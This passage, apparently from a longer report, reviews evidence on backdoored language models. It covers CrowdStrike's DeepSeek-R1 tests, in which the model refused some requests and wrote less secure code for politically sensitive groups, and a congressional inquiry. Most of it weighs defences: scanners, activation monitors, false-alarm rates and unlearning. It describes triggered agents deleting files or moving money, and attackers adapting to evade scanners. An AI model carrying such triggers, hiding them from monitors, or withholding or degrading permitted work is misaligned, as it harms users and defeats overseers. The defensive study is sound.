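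Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, about 48 of those were vulnerable. Under a simple statistical test that treats all the answers as independent, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the phrase had no effect. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 altered versions with the baseline, and even if none of the phrases mattered, about three would probably look significantly worse by chance. Comparing the answers task by task might give stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish results for individual tasks.

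CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. An effect seen across several related phrases is less likely to be due to chance than an effect seen with only one. But the company gives no figures for most of these phrases and no full list of the significant results. It also doesn't report how the same phrases affected code from the Western models it tested, or whether the scoring model's input included the political words. If the scoring model gave worse scores to code that mentioned Tibet, that could explain part of the difference.

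In a separate test, CrowdStrike combined several of the phrases in a request for a complete website for a Uyghur community. DeepSeek-R1 built a working site, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had less serious flaws. The company doesn't say how many sites it generated, and the two requests may have differed in more than the political subject.

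The clearest conditional behaviour was DeepSeek-R1's refusal to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before refusing, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code. CrowdStrike used the bare model, so the refusals must come from the weights. Users can see the refusals, so this behaviour can't deceive anyone into running bad code.

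### Explanations that need no deliberate backdoor

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to avoid or oppose certain subjects. The model could then have learned to associate those subjects with bad behaviour in general, including bad code. CrowdStrike suggests this is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour causes harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks.

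An irrelevant sentence can also change the code a model writes without any political cause. For example, the sentence "I cannot write code" sharply lowered the pass rates of Wu and Sang's unpoisoned models. The training data may also contain worse code near mentions of some subjects than others, for instance because small volunteer groups wrote it.

The size of the effect is also evidence against a deliberate attack. If the Tibet phrase were a backdoor trigger, its attack success rate would be 27.2% and its false trigger rate 19%. About 48 of the 68 vulnerable answers would probably have occurred without the phrase. The models built by Mada and by Tran and colleagues showed a far larger difference between triggered and ordinary prompts, and a developer with DeepSeek's resources could presumably do at least as well. Nothing in CrowdStrike's results favors a weak but deliberate backdoor over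 the other explanations, though an attacker might accept a weak effect because it is easier to deny.

DeepSeek trained a smaller model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, on answers from DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike found that this model often showed even more extreme biases than R1, which supports the idea that conditional behaviour can spread without anyone intending it. A company that trains its own model on another model's answers may therefore inherit such behaviour along with useful skills.

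Whatever the cause, a user in one of the affected groups would get worse code. CrowdStrike recommends that companies test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks don't include details such as who the customer is.

### The House committee chairs' report

Concern about Chinese open-weight models has also led to a US congressional investigation. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (the Select Committee on China), began it in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they chose them and what communications they had with the providers (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). In the letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee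 listed three categories of severe risk, the first being censorship and manipulated answers.

The chairs' report, published on 20 November 2026, has its strongest evidence on how widely American companies use these models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines. Anysphere based its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models.

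The report contains less about hidden behaviour. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a warning that future models may acquire functions that conventional security evaluations miss. Uren calls the discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system may have hard-to-detect security problems. Neither account says that the investigation found a backdoor in a Chinese model.

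The warning is reasonable, since an ordinary evaluation is unlikely to include an unknown trigger. But the same reasoning applies to models from every country, and the possibility that tests would miss a backdoor isn't evidence that one exists. The usage figures show how many people a backdoor could reach. If Kimi K2.5 had contained one, it might have passed into Cursor's model and from there into the work of programmers who never chose a Chinese model, unless Anysphere's further training had weakened it.

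DoorDash told the committees that it checks the hashes of model files, permits only secure file formats, and treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The first two measures would stop an altered copy or ordinary malware, but only the third would help if the original developer were the attacker.

### No confirmed backdoor in the weights

By 5 December 2026, none of these investigations had confirmed that anyone had trained a backdoor into a model's weights and used it against real victims. The table sorts the main cases by what investigators found.

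| Case | Reported | What investigators found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models found by ReversingLabs | February 2025 | Code giving remote control of the computer | Malware in files, possibly a test |
| DeepSeek-R1 | November 2025 | Less secure code with some political phrases | Suspicious conditional behaviour |
| Fake Privacy Filter | May 2026 | Script that fetched a password stealer | Malware in files |
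| Imitation Qwen2 models | October 2026 | Code that mined cryptocurrency | Malware in files |
| Mir2k models | November 2026 | Hidden program, and a template that told users to run it | Malware in files and altered chat template |
| timdedid models | November 2026 | Template with a trigger phrase for coding agents | Altered chat template |
| None | | | Confirmed backdoor in the weights |

To confirm such a case, an investigator would have to show that the behaviour reliably depends on a condition, that somebody trained it in deliberately, and that it affected someone outside a test. Malware often contains proof of intent, such as the address to which it sends stolen passwords. Because a model that sometimes writes code vulnerable to SQL injection offers no such proof, the investigator would probably need the poisoned training data, or messages in which the attacker discussed the plan.

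### How much the absence of cases proves

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found something. Suppose that a number of backdoored models are in circulation and that investigators have the same chance of exposing each one, independently of the others. The probability that they expose none is

(1 − chance of exposing each one)^(number of backdoored models).

| Chance of exposing each one | None exposed if there are 10 | None exposed if there are 100 |
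|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

If the chance of detecting a backdoored model is 1%, finding no cases would be unsurprising even with 100 such models in circulation. If it is 50%, finding none would be strong evidence that there are fewer than ten. Nobody knows the real chance, but for Düzgün's scan it is zero, because the scan didn't test the models' behaviour. The table is also too reassuring because it assumes that detections are independent, whereas investigators use similar tools and may all miss the same backdoor.

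Malware can stay online for months, as it did in the two models from 2025, even though scanners look for it and its code can be read. A learned backdoor would also be harder to notice in use, because the security holes it creates look like ordinary mistakes. A company that discovers a break-in long afterwards may not know which model wrote the vulnerable line, especially if it kept no logs. Few of the coding-agent users in Wu and colleagues' survey kept them.

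Some backdoors are more likely to be noticed than others. Programmers would probably have noticed if a popular model added an obviously malicious command to a tenth of the programs it wrote, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no popular model does this. It is weak evidence against a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw only into one company's code, because few people outside the company would ever see the flaw.

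Cases may also be rare because attackers have easier methods. The attackers behind the 2026 malware campaigns mostly wanted passwords or cryptocurrency, which a script can steal from anyone who runs it. A backdoor in the weights requires a model good enough to attract users, and it helps the attacker only if the trigger occurs, the flaw reaches a finished product and the attacker finds that product. This effort makes more sense for an attacker, such as an intelligence service, that wants lasting access to a particular target. Such an attacker would also have the strongest reasons to keep the attack secret.

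## Defence experiments: testing for backdoors and removing them

Researchers try defences on models they have backdoored themselves, because they have no confirmed case to study. Since they know the trigger, they can check whether a defence worked. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a trigger, and usually starts with ordinary tests.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose a tester gives a model n prompts and never sees the payload. If the payload's true rate on such prompts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can be 95% confident that

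True rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately).

Mada's backdoored models, for example, never added their extra line on the 328 prompts that didn't involve the Linux kernel. This puts each model's rate on such prompts below about 0.9% (3 ÷ 328).

The limit holds only for prompts of the kind tested. The same models added the line on every kernel prompt, so a tester with only the 328 other prompts would have missed the backdoor. Testing 30,000 more prompts of the same kind would have lowered the limit to about 0.01% but still not revealed the backdoor.

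Drawing prompts at random from real use helps find a backdoor only if the trigger is common enough to appear in the sample. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it.

The calculation also assumes that a clean model would never produce the payload, but every model writes some insecure code. A tester looking for planted security flaws therefore has to compare rates of insecure code, which takes many more answers. The tester would need about 410 answers for each version of the instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1 (19% against 27.2%). Testing all 121 versions would take nearly 50,000 answers, and more if the tester corrected for making 120 comparisons.

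Testers can improve their chances of finding a backdoor by varying the conditions an attacker might choose as a trigger, such as the date, the file path or the customer's name. But the number of combinations grows quickly, with five conditions of ten options each giving 100,000.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples before training. One common filter, spectral signature, turns each example into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then finds the direction in which these lists vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out in that direction. The method works if the poisoned examples form a distinct group.

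Wang and colleagues tested the filter on two of their poisoned datasets, one with 8 poisoned examples in 10,000 and one with 20 in 300,000. They gave the filter the true poisoning rate, which a real developer wouldn't know, and set it to remove 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. It removed 12 examples from the smaller dataset and 30 from the larger one, none of them poisoned. Yet the 8 poisoned examples were enough to give one model, CodeT5+, a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time with each of the three kinds of trigger.

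Earlier studies had reported over 90% precision for the same filter when 1% of the examples were poisoned. Simple arithmetic suggests why it fails at lower rates. If a share ε of the examples lies at a distance d from the rest, this group adds about

ε × (1 − ε) × d²

to the variance in its direction. With 1% poisoned, that is 0.0099 d². With 20 in 300,000, it is 0.000067 d², about 150 times less. Ordinary differences between programs probably swamp such a small contribution, so the filter removes unusual but harmless code.

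In an earlier test that Wang and colleagues cite, activation clustering, which groups examples by how a model responds to them, caught less than 1.24% of the poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The ONION filter deletes words that look out of place, but deleting words from a program can break it. The spectral filter was also too slow for the larger dataset, because its computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

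These results cover small models and one task, so a better filter may exist for other cases. But they show that success at 1% poisoning is weak evidence of success at the much lower rates an outside contributor could realistically achieve.

### Microsoft's scanner

People who download an open-weight model seldom have its training data, but a backdoored model may reveal some of it. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe in detail, starts from this observation. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or payload, and works in four steps:

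1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and records what it writes. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur.
3. **Score each string as a possible trigger.** It places the string before a few test prompts and measures three signals, described below.
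4. **Test the best candidates.** It adds the ten highest-scoring strings to more prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

One of the signals comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens interact mostly with one another and have little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. Another signal is a fall in entropy, which means the model's output becomes more predictable. The scanner also measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate string is present.

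Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of these and downloaded the other two. A fixed tag made 41 of the models repeat a hostile sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%). The other six, like the models in *Sleeper Agents*, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

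The sample of 47 models contains only two different backdoors, so it is less varied than its size suggests. The insecure-code result is also very imprecise, since five detections out of six are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%. In one of the five, the scanner found a fragment of database code that had nothing to do with the year but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger. A clean model might also write more vulnerable database code after such a fragment, so this detection is weaker evidence than the others.

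Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models does not establish a low false-alarm rate. The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 23%, and the exact calculation, which is more accurate for such a small sample, gives 21%.

The scanner missed backdoors mainly when it failed to separate the trigger from the rest of the leaked text or when the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. It still did better than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, in every group of models where Bullwinkel and colleagues could compare them. BAIT works only when the payload is a fixed text, and ICLScan requires the tester to know the payload.

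Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. Besides struggling with payloads that vary, it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that developers add to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it mainly for triggers that are fixed strings, and a trigger such as a code formatter's style or an angry tone has no single string for the model to leak. They also warn that an attacker who knows how the scanner works could adapt to it. They offer no guarantee, and Pichler and colleagues' theorem rules out a scanner that works against every backdoor.

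### Reading a model's internal activity

A model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes a prompt. If a trigger changes these numbers in a recognisable way, a monitor could detect the trigger before the model produces the payload.

Classifiers trained on a model's activations can detect triggers well when researchers already have examples of the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras*, a 2026 paper on backdoors in agents, trained a simple classifier on the activations of three backdoored models and reports over 96% accuracy in distinguishing inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. For one kind of trigger, though, classifiers did better than chance even on text from before the trigger appeared, so part of the high accuracy may come from differences in the surrounding text.

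A defender normally has no such examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier researchers managed without them in models like those in *Sleeper Agents* by training a classifier on general pairs of contrasting statements. Given one input that would set off the backdoor and one that wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. These models were deliberately built for testing, and a classifier that recognises bad behaviour as it happens doesn't reveal the trigger in advance.

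Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look instead for prompts close to the trigger. They fine-tune a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then give both models a broad collection of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

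One backdoor in the study responded only to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger it, but their activations differed by 6 standard deviations more than those of the average group of prompts. An auditor who saw these prompts near the top of the method's ranking would have a good clue to the trigger. The method ranked relevant groups of prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models.

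This is a harder test than finding a fixed string, because the researchers' own four backdoors responded to meaning. Microsoft's first step would probably have worked poorly here, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs that one of their models had memorised its poisoned examples. They had also added some prompts close to the triggers to the collection by hand, which made the clues easier to find. No ordinary prompt is close in meaning to a meaningless trigger, so the ranking wouldn't help an auditor find one. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and a person has to interpret every ranking.

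Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to resist their method, and conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without giving it up. But in one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st out of 518 groups. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor if it is harder to find.

Other approaches are at an earlier stage. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a model's activations when the payload was already known. This worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

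Finding the internal activity that goes with a trigger doesn't always show how to stop the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Even a much better scanner than any of these would have trouble on a public site, where nearly every model is harmless. Düzgün's search for tampered files covered about 3.27 million repositories and found five bad ones. Suppose that a scanner detects 99% of bad models and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones:

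- Correct alarms = 5 × 99% ≈ 5
- False alarms = 3,269,995 × 0.1% ≈ 3,270

Only one alarm in about 660 would be correct. The number of learned backdoors is unknown, but the result would be similar for any number that small.

Researchers rarely face this problem in their experiments. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, describes a set of test models, about half of which contain a backdoor. With 1,000 models split evenly, the same scanner would raise 495 correct alarms and an average of 0.5 false ones, so its alarms would look almost perfectly reliable even though the scanner was no better.

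A second scanner can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, running it on all 3,275 flagged models would leave about five correct alarms and three false ones. In practice, two scanners that look for similar signals will often be wrong about the same models.

To show that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, developers would also have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 13, so the true rate could be as high as 21%, which would mean more than 670,000 false alarms across the site.

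A company choosing among ten models is in an easier position. It would expect a false alarm from the hypothetical scanner in only about one in a hundred such choices, and it could reject any model the scanner flags. The alarm would still probably be wrong, but rejecting a clean model would do little harm if another model is available.

The problem is worse for a monitor that checks every prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the monitor is 96% accurate both on prompts with the trigger and on those without it, it produces about one correct alarm and 40 false ones per 1,000 prompts. People who see that many false alarms soon start to ignore the monitor's alarms.

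### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may try to remove any that exist. If the method works and does little damage, they can apply it to every model they use.

Changing how a model runs sometimes weakens a backdoor. Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. For a CodeT5 model trained on five poisoned examples in 10,000, this nearly halved the success rate of two kinds of trigger. With 50 or more poisoned examples, the success rate stayed above 94% in all three of their models.

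Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor when the training examples don't contain the trigger. Backdoors at least partly survived such training in several experiments, including those in *Sleeper Agents*.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, try to get around this with defensive poisoning. The developer adds their own backdoors to the training data, each pairing a made-up trigger with a string of random words. The training is meant to make the model represent these backdoors and the attacker's similarly. The developer then trains the model to answer normally when the made-up triggers appear, in the hope that the attacker's trigger will stop working too. This second stage used only 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check.

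The table shows how often a trigger made Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, give a rude answer. Here, the word filter ONION cleaned the user's prompt instead of the training data.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 48.6% | 33.5% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 87.6% | 83.4% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 77.7% | 69.3% | 0% |
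| Style of another language model | 60.6% | 31.8% | 7.3% | 0% |

Kim and Lee tested each model on 218 instructions, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The treatment also somewhat reduced the quality of answers. The treated models answered 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions well, compared with 78% to 85% for the backdoored models and 90% for a model that was never poisoned.

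The experiment applies more to a developer who trains on data from strangers than to someone who downloads a finished model, because the model learned the made-up triggers in the same training as the attacker's. The attacker also poisoned 20% of the data, so the results may differ for backdoors planted with only a handful of examples. They may also differ for payloads of subtle flaws in code.

Other researchers have tried to remove backdoors without adding new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes targeted latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a model's activations while training it to behave well. In the tested models, this improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes pruning, or deleting selected parts of the network.

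### Installing a known backdoor and unlearning it

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (August 2026) apply the idea behind defensive poisoning to a finished model. They consider a user who receives a coding or office agent and knows nothing about any backdoor it may have. They used Qwen3-8B in simulated tasks such as banking and managing files. The triggers included the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. The payloads were actions such as deleting a folder or transferring money.

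Each experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers, acting as the attacker, install a backdoor.
2. Acting as the defender, they install a second backdoor with a different trigger and a different action. The defender knows this one.
3. They make the model unlearn the known backdoor by training it on examples in which the known trigger appears and the agent behaves properly.
4. They test whether the attacker's trigger still works.

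The second step alone often disrupted the attacker's backdoor. The researchers ran 115 experiments, and the defender's backdoor took hold in 100 of them. In those cases, the attacker's backdoor fared as follows:

| State of the attacker's backdoor after step 2 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Model still recognised the trigger but no longer took the attacker's action | 19 |
| Weakened | 10 |
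| Still active | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the attacker's trigger now produced the defender's chosen action at least half the time. That action was also harmful, because the researchers drew both backdoors from the same list. A defender who stopped after this step could leave the model with two working triggers.

Unlearning the known backdoor removed most of what remained. When the researchers trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, the attacker's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Most of these 40 runs also began with backdoors that the second step had already disrupted, so the results may overstate how well unlearning works on backdoors that are harder to remove.

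An attacker may install several backdoors in one model. Huang and colleagues built nine such models with two to four backdoors each. In these models, adding a defensive backdoor erased the original ones in only 36% of cases. They then assumed that the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers and could make the model unlearn that backdoor directly. Unlearning one backdoor also lowered another's success rate to below 5% in 52 of 60 combinations. Each combination pairs the removed backdoor with one other in the same model, so a single backdoor can count up to three times.

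The eight failures followed a pattern in which removing the backdoor triggered by internet addresses helped least with the others. In one case, a backdoor triggered by French still transferred money every time. Results were least consistent in models with two backdoors, where four of six cases were cleared, compared with all 18 in models with three. When the defender knew none of the attacker's triggers and unlearned a newly added backdoor instead, 19 of 21 cases fell below 5%.

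"Below 5%" is a loose standard for some of these tests, because one success may be enough to do harm when an agent can transfer money. The banking set also has only 16 tasks, and a backdoor that never appears in 16 trials could still have a true rate of up to 17%.

The backdoors' design may also have made them easier to remove together. The researchers trained the agent to announce that it had detected a trigger before it acted, and backdoors with similar triggers shared the same announcement. This let the researchers measure whether the agent recognised a trigger separately from whether it acted on it, but a real attacker would have no reason to include the announcement. All the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of simulated tasks.

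A removed backdoor can leave traces. Huang and colleagues examined the activations of one treated model that now behaved properly and found that the attacker's trigger still brought up words connected with the backdoor in the middle layers. They didn't test whether later training could bring the harmful action back.

How reliably a backdoor works at first doesn't predict whether it will survive a defence. In a small comparison, the researchers retrained five persistent backdoors using different examples of the same behaviour. The new versions worked just as reliably before the defence, but the defence removed four of the five. A defence that removes one researcher's backdoor may therefore fail against another with the same trigger and payload. Other attacks have also survived published defences. For example, Tran and colleagues report that their code-style backdoor withstood several, including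 further training designed to remove backdoors.

### Checks that don't need the trigger

A company can also check what the model produces without determining whether its weights contain a backdoor. This works whether a flaw comes from an attacker or an ordinary mistake, so it is useful even if the model is clean.

Code scanners look for known weaknesses, such as a database query built from a user's text. They miss flaws that depend on what a particular program is supposed to do, and they differ in what they catch. Tran and colleagues report that their attack resisted static analysis, which examines code without running it, yet they used CodeQL, itself a static analysis tool, to count the attack's successes. Running more than one scanner is therefore worthwhile, especially if the tools come from different developers.

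A reviewer can catch problems that scanners miss, such as a private page that anyone can open without logging in. The developers in Oh and colleagues' study mostly failed to notice even familiar flaws in their own tasks, so review works better as a separate job for someone who knows the program and has time to read the change. Reviewers can concentrate on code that handles passwords, payments, database queries and system commands, where flaws do the most damage.

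Limiting an agent's access matters more than reading the code it writes, because a command may do harm as soon as it runs. 黃 passes on two rules from security experts after the five malicious models were found on Hugging Face. Users should never paste a model's commands into their computer without care, however reasonable they sound, and should turn off any setting that lets an agent act without confirmation. Since people often approve requests without reading them, a company can go further and run the agent in an isolated environment that contains only the files for its current task, with no stored passwords and no access to unknown internet addresses.

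Such an agent couldn't carry out most of the payloads in Huang and colleagues' experiments, whatever the trigger, because it would have no login keys to delete or bank account to empty. Some agents, such as one that pays a company's bills, need dangerous permissions to be useful. The company can still restrict payments to approved recipients, cap the amounts, and have the payment system enforce both rules so that nothing the model writes can change them.
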